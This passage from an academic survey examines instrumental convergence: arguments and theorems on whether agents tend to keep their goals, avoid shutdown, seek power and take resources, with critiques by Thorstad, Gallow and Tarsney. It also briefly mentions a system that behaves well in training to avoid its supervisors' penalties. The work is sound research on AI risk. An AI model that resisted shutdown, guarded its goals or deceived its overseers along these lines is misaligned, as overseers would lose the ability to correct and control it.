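4. So there is no time at which dropping the goal violates means-rationality.

In one of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. Nobody offers her any on Monday, and that night she decides to drop the goal. On Tuesday, when it is no longer her goal, she turns down a friend's cake. Southan explains in an online discussion of the paper that she fails to meet "the goal" but never fails to meet "her goal". He accepts that keeping a goal is usually rational and normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it. He denies only that instrumental rationality *requires*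 agents to keep their goals.

Southan, Ward and Semler use the name *delay objection* for the claim that Ronya acts irrationally on Monday, when she sets herself up to refuse the cake. They agree that it is normally irrational to make sure now that you will later lack the means to your goal. But they make an exception when the means you will lack is the goal itself, because then you no longer have the goal when the failure occurs.

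A critic in the discussion challenges this exception with a simplified version of another of their cases. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal and never finish. The critic argues that means-irrationality is failing to take the necessary means to a goal, not failing to achieve it. When Marian decides not to press the button, she still wants a blue wall and knows that she won't get one without pressing it. So her decision is irrational given her goal at the time, even though she will no longer have that goal when the wall would have been finished.

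The critic seems right about Marian. The requirement to take necessary means applies to her on the first day, and it isn't clear why it should matter that she won't have the goal on the second. The exception is also hard to limit to cases like hers. If the chess robot wants to play tomorrow but destroys itself tonight, it won't have any goals when the game fails to take place, so by the same reasoning, destroying itself would not be irrational either.

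Other commenters describe the dispute in terms of how an agent evaluates the future. Suppose an agent can make ten paperclips a day for two days and gets 1 unit of utility per paperclip. Today, while making its first ten, it can also change its goal. If it switches to baking cakes, it will bake ten tomorrow and get 1 unit per cake. If it switches to wanting things to stay as they are, it will do nothing tomorrow and get 1,000 units by its new standard.

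| What the agent counts | Keep the goal | Switch to cakes | Switch to the easy goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's results only | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Both days, by today's goal | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Both days, by each day's own goal | 20 | 20 | 1,010 |

If the agent judges both days by the goal it has when it chooses, it keeps that goal. If it looks only at today, it has no reason to prefer any of the three. If it judges each day by the goal it will have then, it should switch to the easiest goal available. One commenter cites a paper by Tom Everitt and colleagues that concludes that agents resist changes to their goals if they evaluate the future by their current goals.

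Southan replies that his argument is not about what would satisfy an agent most. He suggests that an agent could evaluate the future by its current goal and still treat the failure of that goal as irrelevant in any future where it no longer has the goal. But this makes the goal conditional, because Marian would want a blue wall only for as long as she kept wanting one. By that standard, she would lose nothing by not pressing the button.

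Some goals are conditional in this way. Someone who plans to eat cake tomorrow may not care about missing it if they no longer want any. Other goals are unconditional, such as that of the gardener who wants an oak to stand in a field long after her death. The timing argument therefore succeeds for conditional goals but fails against the critic's reply for unconditional ones. One commenter expects artificial agents to have goals that they judge the future by, partly because people do. Southan finds this plausible, but points out that the expectation relies on more than instrumental rationality, whereas the convergence thesis is supposed to cover agents very unlike us.

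Even an agent with an unconditional goal doesn't always do best by keeping it, as Bostrom's point about promise-keeping showed. A commenter in the discussion gives the example of an agent that wants to make paperclips without killing anyone. It could safely stop caring about killing if killing would never help it make more paperclips. Likewise, Marian doesn't need to press the button if a neighbour will paint the wall blue anyway.

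In the critic's case, Marian also knows what will happen if she doesn't press the button. If she had no idea what the button did, pressing it would still be in her objective interest, but she would not be irrational to leave it alone.

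## Incentives and power in a known environment

To find out whether most goals favour staying on over shutting down, we need a description of what each act leads to in the environment and a way of counting goals. Computer scientists have built several formal models for this purpose. The simplest shows only what affects what.

### What an agent has an incentive to control

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows run from causes to effects. One node stands for the agent's decision, at least one stands for its utility, and the rest stand for other relevant variables. Arrows into the decision show what the agent observes before it chooses. Their main example is a system that recommends posts to a user and gets utility from clicks:

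- original opinions → system's model of the user → posts
- original opinions → later opinions
- posts → later opinions → clicks
- posts → clicks

The designers want posts that suit the user's opinions, not posts that change those opinions to get more clicks. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if it can affect its utility by influencing that variable. A diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through the variable to the utility. The user's later opinions meet this condition, but the original opinions don't because the posts can't affect them, even though the system would benefit if it could choose them.

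A path shows only that an incentive is possible. Suppose political posts polarise the user, who then clicks on 90 out of 100, whereas apolitical posts leave the user moderate and get 60 clicks. The best policy is to show political posts. To test for an incentive, we keep the political posts but give the user the opinions that apolitical posts would have produced. Formally, there is an incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy and some alternative decision *d*,

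E(utility if X were as *d* would make it) ≠ E(utility),

where E stands for the expected value. If a moderate user would click on only 50 political posts, utility falls from 90 to 50, so the system has an incentive to influence opinions. If a moderate user would also click on 90, there is no such incentive, even though the diagram is the same.

The definition excludes side effects. If the best posts also made users sleepy, but sleepiness had no effect on clicks, the system would have no incentive to make them sleepy. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention in a related way and shows that intention and incentive share graphical criteria.

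Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the incentive by rewarding the system for *predicted* clicks, using a separate model of the user's preferences. Changing the user's opinions then no longer affects the system's reward. But this works only if the model predicts clicks from the user's original preferences, not from their preferences after reading the earlier posts.

Everitt and colleagues assume that the arrows in such a diagram reflect the causal structure of the environment. They also define an optimal policy as one that maximises expected utility in the same model, so their definition doesn't allow for an agent that is wrong about its environment. If an agent can be wrong, it matters whether the diagram describes the world or the agent's beliefs. For example, if the chess robot runs on mains power but thinks it has a battery, a diagram of the world contains a path from guarding the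 socket, through the power supply, to the number of games played, but a diagram of the robot's beliefs lacks the first arrow. The robot therefore has an objective interest in guarding the socket, but no belief-relative reason to do so.

We could use either diagram, as long as we say which. The diagram of beliefs better predicts what the robot will do tonight, but the diagram of the world may better predict what long training will produce, because training rewards a system for the actual results of its outputs. Everitt and colleagues want to predict the behaviour of trained systems, so it makes sense that they use the diagram of the world. They acknowledge that their method requires knowledge of the causal relationships and can't compare the strengths of different incentives.

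### Power as average attainable value

A *Markov decision process* is a more detailed model that describes the environment as a set of states. At each step the agent knows which state it is in and chooses an action, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state. The agent maximises its total reward, but it multiplies a reward *t* steps away by γ^*t*. The discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, and is close to 1 for a patient agent.

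Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, leave the reward function open and ask what the rest of the process implies about optimal policies. They start from the view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Let V*(*s*) be the highest total discounted reward the agent can get from state *s* with reward function R. Their measure, which they write in capitals, is

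POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V*(*s*) − R(*s*)] over reward functions.

Subtracting R(*s*) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can't change. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, so POWER doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

For example, suppose a robot in a doorway can either shut down, which is permanent, or go into a hall. From the hall it must enter one of three rooms and stay there. Each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others. In the shutdown state, the robot receives the same reward at every step, so its POWER there is the average of one reward, 1/2. In the hall, it can choose the best of three rooms, so its POWER is 3/4.

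We can also work out how many goals favour the hall. Let *S* be the reward for shutdown, *H* the reward for the hall and *M* the reward for the best room. On the same scale, shutting down is worth *S* and going into the hall is worth (1 − γ)*H* + γ*M*. As with the robot at the junction, the probability that *S* is the lower of the two is the average value of going in:

P(the hall is better) = (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4 = 1/2 + γ/4.

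A robot that considers only the next step (γ = 0) is equally likely to prefer either option. With γ = 0.9, the probability that it prefers the hall is 0.725, and this probability rises toward 3/4 as γ approaches 1.

### "Most goals" without choosing probabilities

This calculation assumed that rewards were independent and uniformly distributed. Turner and colleagues avoid such assumptions by permuting rewards. Suppose a very patient robot gives shutdown a reward of 0.9 and the three rooms 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so it shuts down. If we swap the rewards of shutdown and the first room, it goes into the hall instead. The same swap turns every reward function that favours shutdown into one that favours the hall, and it never turns two different reward functions into the same one. So the reward functions that favour shutdown can't outnumber those that favour the hall.

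An *orbit* is the set of all reward functions that we can make by rearranging the same numbers among the states. Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour one action over another if, within every orbit, at least as many favour the first as favour the second. The claim therefore covers every starting set of numbers, but it gives each arrangement equal weight.

In this example the majority is larger than the definition requires. Four different numbers can be assigned to shutdown and the three rooms in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest number in 6 of them, and a room gets it in the other 18, or three-quarters. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove the same three-quarters bound for an environment from the earlier paper. That environment also has four states in which the agent can remain, including shutdown.

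The general theorem compares the sequences of states that become available after each of two actions. The first action's options *contain a copy* of the second's if relabelling states can turn the second action's sequences into a subset of the first's. If this holds, and the agent can reach the relevant states only by taking one of these two actions, the first action is optimal for most reward functions at every discount rate.

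Exact copies are hard to find. For instance, the robot reaches its final state after one step if it shuts down, but after two if it goes into the hall. Turner and colleagues therefore prove another version for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, for which such delays don't matter. These agents tend to avoid shutdown if they could reach at least two other states in which to remain. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who dies immediately can reach only one final state, but one who survives can reach thousands. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that immediate death may be optimal for as few as one in a million reward functions.

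An action that leads to more POWER isn't always the best action for most goals. Suppose a patient robot can go to a library or a junction. From the library, it can stay or walk on to the junction. From the junction, it can go to a kitchen or a garden and stay there. The library has a POWER of 3/4, because the robot can still end up in the library, kitchen or garden, and the junction has a POWER of 2/3. But if the kitchen or garden is best, going through the library only delays the robot, so going to the library is optimal for only a third of goals. Turner and colleagues use an example with the same figures to prove that such detours are possible. Their theorems about optimal actions therefore don't follow from the definition of POWER alone.

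### Taking resources from a region

Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources, but their theorems are about available states. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models resources directly. It divides the universe into regions, each with its own state. The agent acts in every region, and some actions require resources while others produce them. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states.

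*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* defines a *cheap lunch* as a strategy in one region that always returns the resources it needs and at some point produces more. Building solar panels is an example, since the panels eventually generate more energy than it took to make them. Suppose the agent is indifferent to what happens in region *h*, and *u* is the most utility it can get elsewhere without any resources from *h*. If a cheap lunch in *h* would supply the resources for a strategy that gets more than *u* elsewhere, every optimal strategy extracts resources from *h*. This is because a strategy that extracts nothing from *h* gets at most *u* elsewhere, and what happens in *h* doesn't affect the agent's utility.

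The result also holds for an agent that cares a little about *h*. Suppose the agent can get 10 units of utility elsewhere without the region's resources and 14 with them. If the best and worst states of *h* differ in value by at most 3 units, the agent will still extract the resources. If they differ by 5, the theorem no longer determines what the agent will do.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a universe made of bits. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit, which permanently destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit to flip a 0 to a 1. If it is indifferent to a region with three bits and there are three 0s in regions it cares about, it can burn the three bits to turn those 0s into 1s. An agent that cares about the region also changes it, burning bits or setting them to 1 until at most one 0 remains.

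Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model also allows for trade. In the model, powerful machines benefit from cooperating with people only while trade yields more than taking resources by force. How an agent treats people therefore depends on how well those people can resist, as well as on its goals.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares show what follows *if* an agent is indifferent or nearly indifferent to a region, whereas Turner and colleagues count goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also concede that an agent would have to be "more or less omniscient" to maximise expected utility in a realistic environment. We can use their model to predict what a less capable agent would do if it could work out how, but not when it would work this out.

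### Agents that make mistakes or learn from rewards

Turner and Tadepalli's theorems require a decision procedure to be *retargetable*, meaning roughly that we can change which outcomes it brings about by changing its parameters, such as the reward function. The procedure doesn't have to choose optimally. Given two sets of outcomes, if more changes redirect the procedure from the first set to the second than the other way around, most parameter settings lead to the second. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) argues that useful ways of training AI systems are often retargetable.

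Suppose a robot chooses randomly among shutdown and three rooms, with probabilities proportional to their rewards. If the rewards are 6 for shutdown and 2, 1 and 1 for the rooms, it shuts down 60% of the time. If we rearrange these rewards, the robot shuts down more than half the time only when shutdown gets the 6, which happens in a quarter of the arrangements. So for most reward functions, this robot usually avoids shutdown, even though it often fails to choose the best option. A robot with jammed wheels is not retargetable, because changing its rewards doesn't change where it goes.

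False beliefs can also make an agent hard to retarget. Suppose the three rooms are open, but the patient robot in the doorway has a credence of 0.6 that they are all locked. If they were locked, a robot that went into the hall would stay there forever with a reward of 0. If the four rewards are 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, going into the hall is better in 18 of the 24 arrangements. But the robot goes in only if the reward for shutdown is less than 0.4 times the reward for the best room. This happens only when the reward for shutdown is 0.2, so the robot goes in for 6 arrangements. If it were certain that the rooms were locked, it would not go in for any arrangement. Retargetability therefore allows for some mistaken beliefs, but we can't verify it from the floor plan alone.

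Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider agents whose goals come from training. An agent is rewarded only in the situations it meets during training, so many reward functions fit the same training data but differ in new situations. They ask whether most of these reward functions would lead a trained agent to avoid shutdown. They show that, under certain conditions, we can swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to, without changing any reward it received in training.

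The swap favours survival because the agent can collect the shutdown reward only once. Suppose γ is 0.99, shutdown gives 10 once, and the other state gives 0.05 at every step. The other state's discounted total is 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5, so the agent prefers to shut down. After the swap, shutdown gives 0.05 and the other state's total is 10/(1 − 0.99) = 1,000, so the agent prefers to stay on.

This addresses an important weakness of the earlier theorems, which gave equal weight to goals that no training process would produce. But the argument still needs assumptions about which of the remaining goals an agent is likely to learn. For example, training might favour simple goals, and these might treat shutdown the same way in every situation.

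### What an optimal policy takes for granted

The definitions of POWER and of an optimal policy don't include the agent's beliefs. We calculate V* by searching every possible policy using the environment's true transition probabilities. An agent can reliably follow the best of these policies only if it knows those probabilities or something has shaped its behaviour to suit them. Turner and colleagues recognise that this can give strange results, since one possible policy is to choose the winning lottery ticket, yet it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery.

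They give another example in which an agent can go left or right. On the left, it can easily learn to reach two final states. On the right, almost every action leads to the same final state. Two others can be reached, but each requires its own specific action out of 10^(10^10). With independent, uniform rewards and a patient agent, the right has a POWER of 3/4 and the left only 2/3. But an agent that hasn't discovered the two rare actions can expect only 1/2 on the right, so going left gives it more control.

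Turner and colleagues therefore define a second measure of power, which replaces the optimal policy with the best policy the agent knows. At the starting point, this measure is 1/2 for an agent that acts at random. In the same environment, it rises to 3/4 once the agent can reach the three easy final states and to 5/6 once it can reach all five. The measure depends on the environment as well as the agent's knowledge because it uses the results a policy would actually have, so an agent doesn't gain power by overestimating a bad policy.

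An ordinary Markov decision process also assumes that the agent can see which state it is in. If it can't, the usual approach is to replace the state with a *belief state*, a list of the agent's credences in each possible state. After the agent takes an action *a* and makes an observation *o*, its new credence in a state *s*′ is

*b*′(*s*′) ∝ P(*o* | *s*′, *a*) × Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × *b*(*s*),

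where *b*(*s*) is its old credence in *s*, the sum is over the old states, and ∝ means that we rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the robot in the doorway can wait to see whether it feels a draught. The chance of a draught is 0.8 if the rooms are open and 0.1 if they are locked. Shutdown is worth 0.5 and the best room 0.8. The robot starts with a credence of 0.6 that the rooms are locked, so going into the hall is worth 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and without waiting it would shut down. It then feels a draught. The weights are 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for "locked" and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for "open", so its credence in "locked" falls to 0.06/0.38, or about 0.16. Going into the hall is now worth about 0.84 × 0.8 = 0.67, so the robot goes in.

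Partial observation can remove convergence altogether. Suppose the robot knows that the rooms are open and how much it values each one, but the three doors look the same and it can't leave a room once it enters. It can expect only the average of the three rewards, so its POWER in the hall, calculated from its belief state, is 1/2, the same as for shutdown. Going in is best, by the robot's own credences, for only half of its possible goals. For a robot with a map of the same building, the POWER in the hall and the share of goals that favor going in are both 3/4.

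The permutation argument doesn't automatically extend to belief states. A robot that thinks it is equally likely to be in the kitchen or the garden expects the average of their rewards, so we can't swap this belief state's reward with another's without changing the rewards for the kitchen or the garden. The theorems also apply to finite processes, while there are usually infinitely many possible belief states. Turner and colleagues leave partial observation to future work, though they expect their main conclusions to generalise.

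We also need to know where the agent's first credences come from. The usual model includes a starting distribution and the probability of each observation. If these match the environment's real frequencies, the environment and the agent's past actions and observations determine its belief state. But if the robot starts with a mistaken distribution or misunderstands what a draught indicates, we have to add its own credences to the model.

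### Whether the theorems tell us about real systems

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that using such results to predict catastrophe would require a claim he calls *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means so far that success would permanently disempower humanity, with catastrophic results. But the theorems are about things like preserving options and avoiding shutdown. An agent might value its options, as people do, without being willing to cause a catastrophe to keep them.

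This objection is right about what the theorems prove, and Turner and colleagues largely agree. They say their results don't prove that superintelligent systems will seek power, and that they don't yet understand when POWER-seeking agents tend to disempower others. The theorems may still contribute to a longer argument if other premises connect survival to conflict with people.

Thorstad also questions what "most" shows about behaviour. An agent that maximises its own expected reward isn't affected by what it would do if someone permuted its rewards. The claim is informative only to an outside observer who thinks that designers or circumstances could easily have given the agent one of the permuted goals. Turner and colleagues take this outside view when they suggest using the distribution over reward functions to represent "our prior beliefs" about an agent's goal. But the observer then has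 to decide whether the permutations deserve similar weight.

Designers don't choose goals at random. Thorstad imagines an agent that can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Under most permutations of the moral values of these acts, helping her isn't the best one, but that is no reason to expect a moderately decent agent to hurt her. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that finding one without bad incentives may be hard. Thorstad answers that their theorems don't establish this difficulty, so they need to argue for it.

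Krakovna and Kramar provide part of the missing argument, because even careful designers may leave an agent's goals undetermined in situations that training didn't cover. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) goes further, arguing that a system with harmful goals could behave well during training because it expects its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. The high rewards it received would then reinforce those goals. This argument doesn't rely on counting reward functions, but it assumes that the system has already acquired harmful goals and holds particular beliefs about when people are supervising it.

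Thorstad's most original objection concerns how we count states. Suppose we replace shutdown with *Dreamland*, a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. Each state could be something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine states and there are three rooms outside, a patient agent would prefer Dreamland in 9/12 of the permutations. Defenders of the theorem could accept this, but then designers could make agents safer just by offering them a Dreamland. Defenders could instead say that a sensible agent would see Dreamland's states as much the same, but then they would no longer be relying on a simple count of states.

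The best reply accepts that a simple count isn't enough. If an agent's goals concern only what happens outside Dreamland, all nine states have the same value and should count as one. If the three rooms can still differ in value, three-quarters of the permutations favour them again. But this reply requires an assumption about goals. If the agent also values the three rooms equally, perhaps because it only wants somewhere quiet, the proportion falls to one half. Which options count as different therefore depends on both the environment and what the agent cares about. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* similarly holds that results that rely on substantial assumptions about goals or environments give only limited support to a general convergence claim.

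Thorstad also objects that the models treat agents as "wise fools", clever enough to defeat humanity but simple enough for basic reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) to describe them. A defender can reply that a Markov decision process describes the choice an agent faces, not how it thinks. This is a good reply as long as the states include everything the agent cares about. An agent might accept shutdown when its owner asks for it but resist when a thief does. We would then need separate states for the two cases, and the symmetries the theorem relies on might disappear.

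Thorstad raises related objections to Benson-Tilsen and Soares. In the bit universe, the designers could give the region where people live a high weight, so that the agent would bring resources into it. They could also make the agent ignore acts that people would probably judge catastrophic. Benson-Tilsen and Soares have a partial reply to the first suggestion. If people want a particular pattern of 0s and 1s, an agent that values only 1s will destroy that pattern however much weight it gives to the region. But Thorstad points out that their theorems don't show that designers would fail to specify what people want.

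## Choosing under risk when the goals are unknown

The theorems about Markov decision processes assume that an agent adds up rewards as it moves between states. Two philosophers, Gallow and Tarsney, drop this assumption and ask what an agent would choose if we knew its options and their probable results but had drawn its goals at random. Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis is mostly false. Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that it contains "at least an element of truth". Much of their disagreement comes from what each counts as an outcome.

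### Sia's random desires

Gallow's agent, Sia, is superintelligent, and we know nothing about what she wants. He represents her desires with a function D that assigns a number to every *world*, a complete way things might turn out for all she knows. She calculates expected utilities from D and P(*W* | *A*), the probability she gives to world *W* on the supposition that she does *A*.

He then draws Sia's desires, D, at random under three conditions. First, the expected value she places on a world is the same for every world. Second, her value for each world is as likely to lie a given distance above this average as the same distance below it. Third, how much she values some worlds is independent of how much she values others. He counts an act as convergent, in a weak sense, if Sia has more than a 1/*n* chance of choosing it from *n* acts.

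This tests what Sia would choose, not what would be valuable for her to have. Gallow thinks the second question is sometimes too easy. If "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively with no drawbacks, it is always worth having, but so are birthday candles with no drawbacks. If it means having more options, it may not be worth having, because more options take longer to consider and may make other people resentful.

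Some people have suggested to him that a superintelligence could acquire resources at a lower cost. He replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this assumes something about Sia's desires. The reply is only partly right, because her costs also depend on her abilities. If Sia can earn a fortune in an hour and a human needs ten years, she gives up less time that she could have spent on other things, although her desires determine how much this matters.

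Gallow proves that when Sia has only two acts to choose from, her desires are as likely to favour one as the other, whatever the acts are. The difference between the acts' expected utilities is a weighted sum of her values for the worlds. Since the values are independent and each is as likely to be above average as below it, the sum is as likely to be positive as negative. This holds even for a single choice between surviving and being destroyed, because Sia may value either result more.

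### Leaving less to chance

A bias can appear when there are three or more acts. Gallow assumes that Sia faces a *grand world* decision, in which no world could result from two different acts. For example, calculating digits of pi all day and calculating them after seizing a power station lead to different worlds, even if she ends up with the same digits. He thinks real choices are like this, because an agent may care how it gets what it wants.

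He also assumes here that Sia's values for all worlds come from the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ. The expected utility of an act then has a standard deviation of

σ × √(Σ P(*W* | *A*)²).

The square root equals 1 if Sia is certain which world the act would lead to. It shrinks as she spreads her probability over more worlds, because good and bad possibilities average out. An act with uncertain results is therefore less likely to be either the best or the worst one available.

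Suppose Sia can take one of two prizes she can see, or a sealed envelope that she thinks is equally likely to contain any of several other prizes.

| Prizes the envelope might contain | Probability that she takes the envelope | Probability that she takes a given visible prize |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 34.8% |
| 100 | 25.2% | 37.4% |

Gallow proves that this bias is limited. In a grand world decision with *n* acts, Sia chooses each act with a probability of at least 1/2^(*n* − 1). With three acts, the minimum is 25%, so the probability that Sia chooses the envelope can hardly fall further.

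The bias is also not obviously connected to Bostrom's list. Gallow suggests that cognitive enhancement may leave *more* to chance, since Sia can't tell in advance what she will choose once she is cleverer. If she is a new and disruptive kind of agent, her survival may also make the future harder to predict than her destruction would.

### Keeping desires and keeping choices

Gallow finds some support for goal-content integrity. Suppose Sia will soon choose between *a* and *b*, and can first switch to desires that would make her choose *a*. If she switches, she gets *a* with new desires. If she doesn't, she keeps her old desires and gets whichever of *a* and *b* she now prefers with those desires. She could therefore bring about three worlds, two of them by keeping her desires. If the values she assigns to these worlds come from the same distribution, each world is equally likely to be the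 best, so she keeps her desires with probability 2/3.

This result applies to one kind of decision. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia wants to press the left of two buttons as often as possible, but she can't press it even once without coming to want to press the right button instead. Pressing the right button would change her back. The bias is also compatible with the argument in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, which is about whether rationality *requires* an agent to keep its goals.

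The same reasoning biases Sia toward keeping choices for later. Suppose she is offered one prize a day for five days, and the game ends when she takes one. If each day's prize is equally likely to be her favourite, she waits on the first day with probability 4/5.

Philosophers disagree about how Sia should reason in such cases. A *resolute* chooser picks the best plan for all five days and sticks to it, and four of the five plans begin with waiting. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she will want to do later and compares today's prize with what that would get her. Both usually wait here, but they can choose differently in other cases. In Gallow's example, a predictor that is never wrong has given Sia 100 paperclips if and only if it predicted that she would later hand one back. Gallow supposes that she treats her choices as evidence of what it predicted. She would hand one back if she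 didn't know the prediction, but would see no point in it if she did. A sophisticated Sia therefore gives up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing the prediction and ends up with 9. A resolute Sia hears it, hands one back as planned, and ends up with 99.

The option that leaves an agent more choices is not always the one most likely to keep it alive. Suppose Sia may either refuse to play Russian roulette, ending the game, or pull the trigger, with a 1-in-6 chance of dying. If the game allows only one pull, she is equally likely to refuse or pull. Now suppose she may stop or pull once more if she survives. If her values for the five possible endings are independent draws from a normal distribution, she has about a 64% chance of pulling the trigger the first time. In Gallow's own version, the offers continue for as long as she survives.

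The example shows that a bias toward choices is not the same as a bias toward staying alive, but this result depends on the safe option ending the game. Outside such games, an agent that refuses to play usually still has later choices to make, which it would lose if it died.

### Whole plans and first moves

A commenter in an online discussion of Gallow's draft objects that his simplest model leaves out what makes instrumental goals useful, which is that they put an agent in a better position for later. Gallow extends his theorem about pairs of acts to a resolute Sia's plans. Given any plan for self-preservation and any other plan, she is equally likely to prefer either. The commenter accepts this but denies that it bears on convergence. Sia may be as likely to prefer a plan to make a million small changes to the world as a plan to improve technology and then make 999,999 larger changes,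 even if almost all the plans that are best for some goal begin by improving technology.

For example, the robot at the junction is equally likely to favour any of the rooms, but three of its four plans begin with a right turn, so it will probably turn right first.

Gallow replies that two biases may conflict. More plans may begin with a move that increases Sia's power, but those plans may also leave more to chance, and he doesn't know which bias would be stronger. The commenter answers that we can remove both biases by making the environment fully predictable and giving Sia the same number of actions whether or not she improves her technology. The improvement would still help because each later action would achieve more.

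Whether this works depends on how we draw the goals. Suppose Sia has three moves and a dial set to 0. Each move can turn the dial by 1 in either direction or leave it alone. If she spends her first move fitting gears, each of the other two can turn the dial by 10 instead of 1. She can reach every whole number from −3 to 3 without gears, and −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20 with them.

If her goal is to get as close as possible to a whole number chosen at random from −20 to 20, the gears help for 28 of the 41 targets. But if she values every position independently, the gears are better for only 4/11 of her possible goals and worse for 6/11, because four of the eleven positions she could reach require gears and six require her to do without them.

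So it matters whether positions close together have similar values. Other commenters reject Gallow's independence condition because we should expect an agent to value similar worlds similarly. He intended the condition to express ignorance about Sia's desires, but it makes the strong assumption that learning she loves a world with a billion paperclips would give us no evidence about how she values a world with a billion and one.

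### Why Gallow thinks the biases are too weak

Bostrom used convergence to argue that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence. Gallow answers that Sia can be more likely to do one thing than another without being likely to do either. If you ask Gallow for a number between one and a billion, he is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but he isn't likely to say either.

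He also doubts that the biases favour eliminating people. A world without people might be more predictable, but an attempt to eliminate them would depend on how they responded, which could leave much to chance. People might threaten Sia's future choices, but dealing with other agents also gives her more choices to make. Her bias toward keeping her desires could make her resist being shut down and altered, but people might be useful to her in other ways. The theorems don't show which of these effects would be strongest.

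These points undermine the claim about a default outcome, but they are less reassuring about risk, since an outcome can be dangerous without being probable. Tarsney remarks that a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough reason to worry.

Any argument for catastrophe also needs a premise about how much an agent cares about the people in its way. Thorstad describes two ways it might care too little. In *catastrophic underweighting*, it treats human disempowerment as much less bad than it should. In *rapid swamping*, it values some other goal so much that achievable gains toward that goal outweigh disempowerment, even if it considers disempowerment very bad. An agent with randomly drawn desires could easily have either fault. Thorstad objects that nobody has shown that developers will build agents with such extreme faults.

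### Power as a larger set of lotteries

In Tarsney's decision trees, each option leads to a further tree with its own set of lotteries, so getting into a better position is part of the model from the start. He assumes a finite number of outcomes, at least three. The agent can choose its strategy at random, which lets it mix any lotteries the tree offers. It values each option by the best lottery available after taking that option.

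Tarsney draws the agent's utility function from a distribution that meets three conditions. It is *symmetric* if swapping utilities between outcomes never changes the probability of an assignment of utilities. It is *regular* if it gives every range of assignments, however small, a nonzero probability. It is *almost surely non-uniform* if the probability that the agent values all outcomes equally is 0. Tarsney doesn't require the agent's values for different outcomes to be independent. He calls an expected utility maximiser with a utility function drawn this way a *random agent*.

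He distinguishes three grades of convergence for a choice between two options. A ranking of options is *weakly* convergent if a random agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked option as the lower-ranked one, *strictly* convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose it, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. In each case, the condition must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

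Tarsney takes power to be the ability to bring about a wider range of lotteries, and considers four ways to define "wider".

| Power relation | When one option gives more power than another | Strongest grade guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | It offers every lottery the other offers, and more | Strict |
| Interiority | It offers every lottery the other offers, and every small variation on each | Absolute |
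| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after we relabel the other option's outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after we relabel the other option's outcomes | Strict |

With three possible outcomes, we can picture every lottery as a point in a triangle, where each corner gives one outcome for certain. The lotteries an option offers form a region of the triangle. This region has no dents or holes, because the agent can mix lotteries by choosing among them at random.

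The proof of the inclusion result begins with the larger region, which can't be worse because it contains everything in the smaller one. It also contains a lottery outside the smaller region. Because the smaller region is convex, a straight line can separate it from this extra lottery. Some utility function increases across the line toward the extra lottery, so an agent with that function prefers the extra lottery to everything in the smaller region. The same is true of all sufficiently similar utility functions, and by regularity these have positive probability. A random agent therefore sometimes prefers the larger region and never prefers the smaller one. When it is indifferent, it chooses at random, so it chooses the larger region more than half the time.

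For example, suppose one option guarantees outcome 1, while the other lets the agent choose outcome 1 or outcome 2. An agent that never values two outcomes equally has a 1/2 chance of preferring outcome 2, in which case it takes the second option. Otherwise it prefers outcome 1, which both options offer, so it picks either option with equal probability. Overall, it takes the second option with probability 3/4.

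The proof for interiority is shorter. It starts with the best lottery the weaker option offers. The stronger option offers every small variation on that lottery, including one that moves a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. This is an improvement unless the agent values all outcomes equally, which has probability 0. Suppose the weaker option gives three outcomes a probability of 1/3 each, while the stronger one also lets the agent move up to 0.05 of probability from any outcome to any other. An agent with utilities 1, 0.5 and 0 gets an expected utility of 0.5 from the weaker option and 0.55 from the stronger one.

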